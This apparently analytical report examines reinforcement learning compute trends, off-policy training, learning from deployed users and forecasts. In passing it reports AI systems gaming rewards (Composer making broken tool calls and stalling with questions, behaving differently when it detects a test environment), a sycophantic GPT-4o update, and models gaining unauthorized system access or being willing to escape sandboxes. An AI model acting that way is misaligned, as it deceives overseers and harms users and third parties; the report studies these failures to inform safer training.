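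Even when both groups of chips hold the same weights, the data can differ slightly from what the model being trained would produce, because generation and training software round numbers differently. Cursor found that a fast approximation to division, used when compressing numbers to four bits, made training diverge after about a hundred updates. Kimi K2.5 sends each token through only some of its weights, so Cursor records which ones each token used during generation and uses the same ones during training.

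### Speed and staleness in three systems

Running generation and training at the same time doesn't by itself save chip-hours, because each phase gets only some of the chips. Suppose 256 chips take 60 seconds to generate a batch and then 40 seconds to train on it. If 154 of them generate while the other 102 train, each phase takes about 100 seconds, so the system still finishes one batch about every 100 seconds.

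Separating generation from training makes each step faster because chips no longer sit idle while the longest rollout finishes, and each group of chips has more free memory and can use settings suited to its work. For Meta's largest model, with 405 billion weights, a synchronous step took 636 seconds on 1,024 chips. Separating the two phases and spreading each copy of the model over half as many chips cut this to 241 seconds. Further changes of the same kind cut it to 101 seconds, and 8-bit arithmetic in the generators helped bring it down to 60.

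| System | Speed gain | Staleness | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaRL (Meta) | 2.5 times at 8 billion weights, 4 times at 70 billion, 10.7 times at 405 billion | one or more updates | maths scores similar to synchronous RL, at 8 billion weights only |
| ScaleRL (Khatri and colleagues) | steeper improvement per chip-hour, with no overall multiple | up to 8 updates | limits of 4 and 8 worked equally well |
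| Composer 2 (Cursor) | not given in the main text | not given in the main text; new weights sent after every update | scores rose throughout training |

ScaleRL is the recipe behind Khatri and colleagues' performance curves. In the main text, they report that PipelineRL, an asynchronous method, reached a similar performance ceiling to the older batch method, only faster, but in an appendix they claim that it changed the ceiling. In their longer runs, the two ceilings differed by no more than the margin of error, so the benefit seems to be mainly speed.

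Sending the weights is no longer much of an obstacle. Meta transfers all 405 billion weights of a model in about two seconds. Cursor sends only the changes, which compress to a few gigabytes for a trillion-weight model. This allowed it to generate rollouts in both the United States and Europe.

### How far staleness can go

Ordinary GRPO performs worse as its data get older. *BAPO* (2025) reports that older data made training less stable and the model's choices less varied. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 1,600 updates with three algorithms. Average accuracy fell for all three when they made 16 updates per set of rollouts instead of 4. Even so, 80–95% of the old tokens passed their test for consistency with the current model.

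The number of updates is an incomplete measure of staleness because updates differ in size. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the synchronization interval *S* and the learning rate *η*, which sets the size of each update. They used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights and no correction for staleness. Training stayed stable as long as the product of the two was below a roughly constant limit:

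$$S \times \eta \lesssim \text{constant}$$

If a run tolerates an interval of 4 at some learning rate, an interval of 16 requires a learning rate about a quarter as large, so the model moves about the same distance between refreshes. For uncorrected GRPO, a longer interval therefore gives more updates from each copy of the generator but not much more learning. Song and colleagues also warn that lowering the learning rate may only postpone a collapse, so a steadily rising reward doesn't prove that a run is stable.

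Much of this trouble seems to come from how GRPO uses old data, not from the data themselves. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapses to tokens in failed attempts that the current model has become unlikely to write. Lowering their probability further destabilizes the model. The usual clipping rule prevents this but also discards useful information, and relaxing the rule restored strong learning early in the run.

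Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replaced GRPO's objective with one designed for old data, called OAPL. It gives each attempt a target probability. For a group of eight, it first calculates a baseline:

$$\hat V = \beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} e^{r_i/\beta}\right)$$

With three passes, five failures and *β* = 1, the baseline is about 0.50. OAPL then moves the logarithm of each attempt's probability ratio towards the attempt's reward minus the baseline, divided by *β*. Passing attempts should become about 1.65 times as probable and failing ones about 0.61 times. The model's success rate would rise from 37.5% to about 62%. Further updates on the same data have the same target, so the model needs new rollouts to improve further.

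A model with 4 billion weights did better on three mathematics competitions when trained with OAPL than with GRPO on data at most one update old. The OAPL run refreshed the copy of the model that generated its data only every 50 updates, and training also stayed stable with an interval of 100 updates. For coding, Ritter and colleagues used just two rounds of training, with about 400 updates in the first. Their model matched DeepCoder, an open model trained with a version of GRPO, after about 200,000 rollouts, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000.

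This is good evidence that RL can work without very fresh data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of staleness, because the algorithm changed too. Ritter and colleagues also reported the best of four saved models from the second round. The baseline they measured was lower than DeepCoder's published score, which they couldn't reproduce.

### When "online" stops being the right word

Counting how often a model gets new data from its own improved behaviour during a run seems more useful than setting a limit on the number of updates. R1-Zero got a new batch about 650 times. Ritter and colleagues' coding model got one new dataset after the first, so "repeated rounds" describes its training better than "online".

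A run could reasonably be called online if the copy of the model that generates its data is never more than about 1% of the run's updates behind the copy being trained. R1-Zero's oldest data were 15 updates behind in a run of 10,400, or 0.14%. In a run as long as Khatri and colleagues' largest, a limit of 8 updates would be 0.11%. Both would still count as online if the threshold were several times stricter, so its exact value hardly matters for current RL.

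Longer tasks could change this. The median software engineering rollout in Microsoft AI's production run took 93 minutes. With an update every five minutes, the weights that started such a rollout would be about 18 versions old by the time it finished. A 10-hour rollout would lag by 120 updates, or 12% of a 1,000-update run. Even if the system loaded new weights during the rollout, the model would be finishing work that a much older version had started.

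### What could reverse the pattern

Long rollouts also make reuse more attractive, because each one takes so much compute to generate. With ScaleRL's split between generators and trainers, generating rollouts takes four times as many chip-hours as training on them once. Passes after the first would take most of the chip-hours only if the developer trained on each rollout more than six times. In FLOP, three passes in total would be enough, since generation takes 2 operations per parameter per token and each training pass takes 6.

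Ritter and colleagues made four passes over their second coding dataset, so three is not extreme. Composer 2, by contrast, never trained on the same prompt twice. A developer can also reuse part of a rollout. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) proposes starting attempts at hard problems from very off-policy prefixes, which are opening sections that the current model didn't write. The model still generates the rest, so most of the tokens could be fresh even though the compute-intensive beginning is old.

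The clearest sign of a reversal would be a frontier run that used each rollout many times and did as well as training on fresh rollouts. The coding result from Ritter and colleagues points in that direction, but it came from a model with 14 billion weights and a few hundred thousand rollouts.

Adding old rollouts to the next model's pretraining data would let that model learn by imitation much of what its predecessor learned by RL, so it would need less RL to reach the same level. This would lower RL's share of training compute, but it wouldn't make the remaining RL offline. The new model would still need its own attempts at tasks its predecessor couldn't solve, because there would be no successful rollouts to imitate.

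## Learning from live systems and real users

Nearly all the fresh rollouts that developers describe come from simulated environments. Much less RL is "online" in either of the stricter senses, where the model acts on live systems or learns from its users. Cursor has given by far the fullest account of a language model that learns from its users within hours, but it still does most of its RL in simulation.

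### Cursor's two loops

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues explain its reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

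The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to reject fewer. If they had accepted 30% of suggestions before the change, rejections would have fallen by about 30%.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version and records how users respond to its work.
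2. Once it has billions of tokens of these interactions, it converts the responses into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

| | Tab, September 2025 | Composer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user responds to | one suggested edit | the work of an agent |
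| Volume | over 400 million requests a day | billions of tokens per cycle |
| Time per cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | about 5 hours |
| Measured change | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | edits stay in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fall by 3.13%, latency falls by 10.3% |

The Composer figures come from Cursor's A/B tests on Composer 1.5. The gains are small, and two of the three measures probably resemble the reward, so some improvement in those two was to be expected. The figures do reflect real work, though, which a benchmark score may not.

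Jackson and colleagues give a good reason to learn from real users despite the trouble. Cursor can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes their mind and notices when something is wrong. A second model can play the user, but the agent then learns to satisfy a simulated user rather than a real one.

The loop also exposed two mistakes in the reward. Cursor had been discarding any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed it falling and changed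 the reward.

In both cases the model had found a way to score zero when an honest attempt would probably have scored below zero. Tab's reward deliberately includes the same option because it is often best for a completion model to suggest nothing, though doing nothing is seldom best for an agent that has been given a job.

### Why user feedback stays a finishing step

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, discuss the loop's limits in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Dzhulgakov calls the loop "the cherry on top". People won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Cursor therefore has to teach reasoning and tool use first in simulation, where a failed attempt wastes some chip time instead of a customer's time.

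Learning from users is also statistically inefficient. In simulation, the model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, and comparing them shows which behaviour worked. A user's request gets only one attempt. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. If the training program compares every result with the overall average of 50%, the average squared difference is 0.25. If it could compare each result with the success rate for requests of that difficulty, the figure would be 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Most of the variation in the training signal therefore comes from how hard the request was, and the developer needs roughly five times as many attempts to average out the noise. This helps explain why Cursor needs such large batches. Cassano adds that the chips doing the training sit idle for long periods while the data come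 in.

Cursor doesn't publish how much compute the loop takes, but we can roughly estimate it. If each cycle trains once on 5 billion tokens and the model has 32 billion active weights, like Kimi K2, a cycle takes about 10²¹ FLOP at 6 operations per weight per token. Two months of five-hour cycles would take about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.8% of the compute that Cursor appears to have put into Composer 2.5. That share would be 0.2% with 1 billion tokens per cycle and 1.6% with 10 billion. The share of chip-hours would be higher because of the idle time.

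The estimate leaves out the compute used to generate the tokens, which Cursor had to use anyway to serve its customers. In simulation, tokens are generated only for training, so that compute has to be counted. A developer could therefore learn a great deal from its users while RL on live use remained a modest part of its training compute.

RL from deployment probably accounts for well under 1% of the industry's RL compute, because Cursor's budget is small next to those of the largest laboratories. This estimate could be too low if one of those laboratories runs a similar loop and hasn't described it. Cursor said in its September 2025 post about Tab that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

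### Other systems that learn from use

*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by RLinf, which develops software for RL, calls Tab the first successful use of online RL to improve a production service. That claim is plausible only for language models, because companies had already used RL in other products, such as systems that match supply with demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data, and that deployments in these other products confine RL to a narrow component with plenty of logged feedback. Tab fits this pattern well, but Composer is more ambitious because the learner controls a whole agent.

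Meta's researchers used feedback less directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, then used its predictions as one reward in RL, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live A/B tests, Love reactions rose by 28%. A reward model can score any number of attempts at the same prompt, so this method isn't limited to one attempt per request. But its predictions of what users like may be wrong for answers unlike those that users have already rated.

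Meta's method is hard to classify because the reward comes from deployment but the rollouts can come from an ordinary training run. If RL from deployment includes every run whose reward model learned from users' ratings, its share of RL could already be substantial at companies with popular chatbots. Its share is tiny under the stricter definition, which requires the rollouts themselves to be users' sessions. A forecaster who doesn't choose a definition could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

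Several research projects try to learn more from each conversation than a rating provides. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations and on what users wrote when an answer disappointed them. This improved results on reasoning tasks as well as on matters of taste. The training data were fixed, and the paper recommends running the method in a continuous loop but did not try it.

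Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for personal agents in *OpenClaw-RL*. Their system uses whatever follows each action, such as the user's reply or an error message, to judge whether the action worked. If the reply also indicates what the agent should have done, the system turns that into feedback on individual tokens. When a user writes "no, use the other spreadsheet", for example, the system marks the action as a failure and identifies the choice of spreadsheet as the mistake. A separate server does this work, so the agent can keep answering while it learns.

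Developers could also alternate between learning during use and slower analysis of the logs between releases. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes this cycle as the way RL normally works in practice, and notes that the two phases can overlap. The cycle is realistic for laboratories that release a new version every month or two, though most of their data would be stale.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

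RL in live environments has a different difficulty, which Dwarkesh Patel describes in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He notes that models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop or filed a tax return. He thinks this is partly because a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it from exactly the same starting point.

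A coding task meets this condition because the developer can copy the repository as many times as it likes. Amazon's checkout page doesn't meet it, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents placing orders, and every order changes the site for the next agent.

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so it can reward luck when attempts on a live system affect one another. Suppose eight copies of a model try to buy concert tickets on a live site that has only three left. All eight take the same correct steps, though they word them differently. The first three succeed and get an advantage of +0.625, and the other five get −0.375. The update then makes some wordings more likely and others less likely, purely because of who arrived first. The developer could average this out over enough attempts, but can't run that many on a live site.

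The difficulty of training on live systems depends on what the agent does. Reading a public web page hardly changes it, so many copies of a research agent can read the same page, or even a stored version of it. Agents can't repeat purchases, bookings and messages as freely. RL is therefore likely to use live environments for search and reading first.

Developers can build copies of popular websites, and Dwarkesh Patel expects computer use to improve a lot once models can write faithful copies themselves. His argument is stronger for work such as starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times to find out which decision won it. To learn from such cases, a model would have to get much more out of each experience than current RL does.

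He also accuses the laboratories of throwing away their most valuable data. He estimates that a laboratory uses 30–50% of its compute to serve users, and he says this work does nothing to improve the model, even though it shows how organizations really operate and which mistakes the model tends to make.

There is enough of this data. Suppose a laboratory uses 40% of its chip time for serving. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, but by Pope's figure, generation uses chips only 30% as efficiently. Training once on everything the model wrote would then take 40% × 3 × 0.3, or 36% of the laboratory's chip time. That would be enough to make deployment the source of most RL, but trustworthy rewards for what happened in those sessions are scarce.

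A developer can also use what it learns from deployment without training on user interactions, by studying what users ask for and building simulated tasks that resemble it. Rush writes that the tasks in Composer 2's RL reflect the full range of what programmers ask the agent to do. Cursor ran these tasks in sandboxes, on a platform that can hold hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Information from deployment shaped that training, though none of the rollouts came from users. This compromise keeps the advantages of replay, but the model can't learn from anything the simulation fails to copy. According to Cassano, Composer sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that it doesn't use in production.

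### Whether a long enough context would do instead

Many researchers doubt that models need to update their weights from use. Dwarkesh Patel fairly summarizes their argument, which is that models already learn within a session from what they have read and tried. An employee may take six months to become useful, but if six months of experience fitted into a model's context (the text it can take into account at once), the model could be just as well informed without further training. They add that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so it doesn't matter much if training is inefficient.

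A weaker version of the argument doesn't need an enormous context, because the model could write notes and look them up later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that frontier developers already train this skill when they train models to summarize a long session in order to continue it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents whose weights never change but which keep a memory of feedback from earlier tasks. In its weakest form, the feedback is a single bit that records whether the final state of a database was correct, much as a company might learn only that a customer's complaint was resolved. This feedback is always accurate, so the experiment tests whether agents with a memory can use such signals, but not how well they cope with unreliable ones.

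The volume of text is a problem for the strong version. An agent that works for 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time employment, at 50 tokens per second produces 180 million tokens. Composer's context holds 200,000 tokens, so this output would fill it 900 times. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) add in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that the memory a model needs for its context grows in proportion to the context's length and soon exceeds the memory needed for the model's weights. They work for Baseten, which sells services for running and training models.

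Notes avoid that problem, but they have to leave out almost everything. They preserve facts and instructions well, while a sense of which of two designs will cause trouble later is harder to write down. That sense seems to be the kind of thing people mean when they say a colleague has become good at the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Dwarkesh Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a serious weakness.

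If notes and long contexts prove good enough, RL could still grow, because developers use it to teach models to write and use notes. During RL in simulation, Composer learned to write summaries that let it continue for millions of tokens. Success with notes and long contexts would therefore delay RL from deployment and, if anything, bring the first crossover closer.

### Late, noisy and flattering rewards

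*Position* (2026), a paper on deployed RL systems in general, argues that a system which ignores the rewards it receives after release will perform worse than it could for as long as it runs. This assumes that rewards keep arriving, but *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) notes that real users are often reluctant to give explicit feedback. Developers of language models therefore often have to infer it from behaviour, which can be ambiguous. A programmer who deletes a model's edit may have disliked it or may have changed the plan.

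Longer tasks give clearer rewards, because the user judges a finished piece of work rather than a single edit, but the rewards arrive later. Composer currently gets a response within about an hour. If an agent works all night and its user looks at the result the next day, the loop can complete only about 60 cycles in two months, compared with nearly 290 if each cycle takes five hours. Cursor has been shortening its cycle, but Cassano expects that the company will have to lengthen it again as tasks grow.

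A more serious problem is that users sometimes reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had started to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that had been limiting flattery. The A/B tests had not clearly shown the problem, since the people in them liked the model.

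Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get things done, because they complain about each attempt and the developer can act on the complaint. This is convincing for broken code, which the programmer will eventually discover. But users don't complain about flattery, or about a confident wrong answer that they can't check, so their feedback is probably most reliable for work where automatic graders were already available.

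A developer could reduce the problem by waiting for evidence that doesn't depend on the user's mood. Whether an edit is still in the codebase a month later is better evidence than whether the programmer thanked the agent for it. But after a month, the data would be very stale.

### Consent, forgetting and testing

The most informative sessions often belong to companies that don't allow training on them. Anthropic's consumer terms, announced in August 2025, let individual users choose whether the company may train on their chats. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if not. The terms don't cover business customers. A lab that relied on chats from consenting individuals would learn little about work inside large organizations, which is what Dwarkesh Patel most wants models to learn.

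When a model trains on data soon after it is collected, developers have less need to store that data for long. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a model that trains once on each action one person takes on a computer, then discards the record. This partly protects the person's privacy, though the weights may still retain something private. But a developer who later discovers a faulty reward can't check which examples caused the damage.

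Another option is to train a separate version for each customer. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a customer's context into the model's weights. Customers may agree to this more readily because their data would improve only their own copy. However, each copy would have far fewer examples to learn from.

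New training can also damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so a thousand updates on web programming might make the model worse at statistics. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a method for it called continual backprop and has co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, so he has reason to be optimistic. Cursor manages the risk by checking each version for regressions, and it can go back to simulation and train a new model.

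Those checks are good at measuring averages. Suppose 80% of edits stay in the codebase and an update raises this by 2.28%, to about 81.8%. A test with about 7,300 edits from each version would probably detect the difference, and Cursor could collect that many quickly. Rare failures are much harder to find. If a version does something harmful in one session out of 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. By then Cursor may have released several more versions.

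Testing before release has missed important failures even when the model stayed the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had written new tests and added monitoring. This supports releasing models gradually and learning from what happens, but not letting their weights change every few hours with only a regression suite to check them.

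### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for cybersecurity skills gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. Although the incidents happened during evaluations, both companies also paused some RL. An RL run resembles these evaluations because the model runs code, uses tools and keeps trying things until something earns a reward. The same worries hardly apply to pretraining, where the model only predicts text.

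OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It disclosed a two-week pause in RL on the latest models it intended to release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while smaller-scale training continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. The large run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

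Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of its RL had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

That spring, Anthropic had already been producing environments faster than it could check them. In February it had discarded three days of training on one model after finding signs of reward hacking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. To study the effects of such flaws, Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's released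 models did not behave that badly in the same tests.

This experiment is a reason for frontier laboratories to be wary of learning from users. Anthropic can inspect and certify an environment before a run, but nobody can certify the reactions of millions of people in advance, and both of Composer's exploits were discovered only after the model had learned them. It is tolerable for a model in a code editor to learn to ask too many questions, but a habit of gaming rewards would be more serious in a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic has also said that its checks before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

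Of the new safeguards, a pause of a few weeks barely changes RL's share of a year's training compute, but monitoring may change it more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If 80% of an RL run's chips are generating rollouts, monitoring every rollout adds 16% to the run's compute. A run that would have taken 40% of a model's chip-hours, with pretraining taking the rest, would then take about 44%. Whether monitoring counts as RL is debatable, but a laboratory adding up its chip-hours would probably include it.

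Live environments have become harder to use. OpenAI has put more barriers between its riskier research workloads and the internet, and Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both can make exceptions, but each one now needs a justification, which isn't required for using a copy of a website inside the sandbox. Over the next year or two, the most capable models will probably do most of their RL on computer use with copies.

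In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before starting a frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries with dangerous equipment have long used them before putting a system into operation, and OpenAI's proposal would have developers make the argument earlier, before training starts. OpenAI already requires an alignment evaluation before it gives more of its staff access to a model like Astra.

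If a rule required safety cases for training, a laboratory could write one for a single large run that takes months. The extra weeks of preparation would delay the run without making it smaller. But the laboratory could not write a new safety case every five hours, so to learn continuously from users it would need one that covers the whole training loop, including how far the weights may drift before someone examines the model again.

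## Published forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasters made most of their dated predictions about RL and online learning before the incidents and pauses of 2026. Few of those dates have arrived, and most of the predictions describe what models will be able to do rather than how developers will divide their compute. Epoch AI's May 2025 extrapolation is one of the few that deals with compute directly, and a short formula reproduces it.

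### How long RL needs to catch up

Suppose RL starts with a fraction *s* of pretraining's compute. Each year RL compute grows by a factor *g*_RL and pretraining compute by a factor *g*_pre. The ratio of RL to pretraining after *t* years is *s*(*g*_RL/*g*_pre)^*t*, and it reaches 1 when

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g_{\text{RL}} - \ln g_{\text{pre}}}$$

At that point RL takes half of the two combined. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining and grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold in a year. With pretraining growing fourfold a year, RL catches up after

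$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1000 - \ln 4} \approx \frac{4.61}{5.52} \approx 0.83\ \text{years}$$

or about 10 months. Starting at 10% looks like a large advantage, but if RL then grows only tenfold a year, catching up takes about 2.5 years.

The table gives the wait for other combinations, with pretraining always growing fourfold a year.

| RL at the start, relative to pretraining | RL grows 1,000× a year | 100× a year | 10× a year | 5× a year |
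|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 14 months | 23 months | 6.8 years | 28 years |
| 1% | 10 months | 17 months | 5.0 years | 21 years |
| 3.8% | 7 months | 12 months | 3.6 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 5 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |

The wait until RL takes most of the training compute depends most on RL's growth rate. Lowering the starting ratio fiftyfold, from 10% to 0.2%, makes the wait 2.7 times as long. Lowering RL's growth from 1,000-fold to tenfold a year makes it six times as long. The starting ratio affects the wait only through its logarithm, but the wait grows without limit as the two growth rates approach each other.

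The date when RL catches up depends more on pretraining's growth rate when RL is growing more slowly. Raising pretraining's growth from fourfold to fivefold a year adds less than two weeks in the 10-month example, but almost ten months in the 2.5-year example. If the developer in the second example kept its old base model, so that pretraining didn't grow, RL would catch up in exactly one year.

So the date depends less on which estimate of R1-Zero's ratio is right (0.2%, 3.8% or 20%) than on how fast RL compute is growing now. The largest laboratories don't publish that growth rate.

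### Epoch AI's extrapolation

Epoch AI based its growth rate for RL compute on the tenfold increase between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. If such jumps continued, RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs "perhaps within a year". After that it could grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year. In a footnote, Epoch estimates that RL would probably catch up with the largest runs by 2026 if the leading models were somewhere near DeepSeek-R1 and RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months.

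The formula gives the same answer. Epoch AI estimated at the time that R1's RL used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, so *s* was at most 0.6%. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it catches up after 11 months, which is December 2025 counting from R1's release. Tenfold growth every three months would move the date to September 2025, and every five months to April 2026.

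DeepSeek's later disclosures lower the starting point by a factor of about 100. The next table shows how this changes the result, and what happens if RL has to match only the model's own pretraining instead of the largest run in the world.

| RL compute at the start | Time to match the largest runs (10²⁶ FLOP, growing 4× a year) | Time to match DeepSeek-V3's pretraining (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fixed) |
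|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as first estimated | 11 months | 3 months |
| 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, from DeepSeek's disclosures | 21 months | 11 months |

With the corrected figure, the same method gives October 2026 instead of December 2025. Epoch AI was forecasting the harder target. If a developer's base model is small, RL can take most of that model's training compute without reaching that target.

It is hard to say whether the forecast came true. RL compute did grow very quickly, and xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that at least one large developer was using roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces would put OpenAI and Anthropic well past that point by late 2026, though its latest quarters are estimates and it combines RL with other post-training. Google appears to be an exception. If its post-training used about 5% as much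 compute as pretraining when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, growth at Epoch AI's rate would have made the two equal in under seven months, before the end of 2025. But Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Google's post-training was still small compared with other laboratories'.

Epoch AI was therefore right about the direction. The date it gave has not been confirmed for any large laboratory and was probably too early for Google. But its forecast was conditional, and it had warned that developers might run out of suitable problems or that the cost of experiments might hold RL back.

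The pace of AI progress can't answer the question either. Epoch AI thought that reasoning models might improve more slowly once RL had caught up, but also said that better data and algorithms could have caused most of the models' progress so far. In that case, progress would continue after the growth of RL compute slowed, and outsiders would see no sign of the slowdown.

### A market that may never resolve

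Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write and judge. Its question *End of pre-training era for language models* is the published forecast closest in subject to the first crossover. It resolves YES if someone fine-tunes a language model "for more FLOPs than it is pre-trained for" before 2026.

The model must be new since 2022 and have frontier performance, defined by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. "Fine-tuning" covers all RL, training on synthetic data, and any supervised training that deliberately follows pretraining on a generic dataset. Training on images together with text counts as pretraining by default. If it is unclear whether a model has qualified, the creator waits another year and resolves the question N/A if it is still unclear.

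This condition is easier to meet than RL taking more than half of training compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining, 30 for mid-training and 80 for RL. Mid-training and RL both count as fine-tuning under the question's definition, and together they use 110 units, so the answer is YES even though RL is only 38% of all training compute.

A 2024 Manifold comment estimated that Meta used about 100 billion tokens to post-train Llama 3.1, under 1% of the number used for pretraining. Another commenter thought the question hardly made sense, because a model needs very little SFT data to learn the desired behaviour. That was a reasonable point about SFT, but developers soon found a much larger use for post-training compute in RL.

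The price was 22% by February 2025, according to a list of related questions on Manifold's *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*. By September, after Grok 4's launch, it had doubled to 44%. In the December copy of the Manifold page, which shows a price of 42%, one user admitted they had been wrong to expect video and other new kinds of data to keep pretraining ahead, and said "the recent Grok release" had changed their mind.

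The deadline passed without a clear answer. On 9 January 2026 the creator reopened the question until the end of the year and offered to resolve it sooner if anyone could supply FLOP numbers for a 2025 run. A commenter suggested Grok 4 but called the published chart "pretty weak evidence". Composer 1.5 was released in February 2026, too late to count. At the end of March the question was still open, at 37%.

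Manifold returns people's stakes when a question resolves N/A, so the price of 37% reflects only how likely traders thought YES was relative to NO. It doesn't mean they saw a 37% chance that the crossover had happened. The price would be 37% if the chances were 37% for YES and 63% for NO, with no possibility of N/A, but also if they were 10% for YES, 17% for NO and 73% for N/A, since 10/27 is about 37%.

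The rules also make NO much harder to prove than YES. One developer could prove YES by publishing figures for one model, but proving NO would require good figures for every frontier model trained in the period, which nobody outside the laboratories has. Under a strict reading of the rules, anyone who bought YES would either win or get their stake back, so the price should have been close to 100%. It was much lower, which suggests that traders expected the creator to settle on NO if no evidence turned up. The price may also mean very little, since only 24 people had traded, with a total volume of about 2,300 units of play money.

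Developers also bias the evidence by choosing what to publish. Cursor and xAI advertised large amounts of RL because it made their models look advanced, while a developer that still spends most of its compute on pretraining has little reason to say so. Disclosures will therefore tend to make the crossover look more common than it is, even if they are all accurate.

A question about a public statement would be easier to resolve. Forecasters could estimate the probability that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI will state before 2028 that RL used more FLOP than pretraining for a released model. The question would resolve NO if none of them did, so people could find out whose forecasts were good. The answer would depend on disclosure as well as compute, so a forecaster who wanted the probability of the crossover itself would also have to estimate how likely a laboratory is to announce it.

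### Forecasts that RL's share will stall or fall

Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that RL's share of training compute will stop rising once RL grows only as fast as the total. Ord was more pessimistic about RL, and in late 2025 he expected one or two more large jumps at most. If RL runs stopped growing just as they matched pretraining, and pretraining kept growing fourfold a year, RL's share would fall from 50% to 20% after one year and 6% after two, even if no one cut the compute spent on RL.

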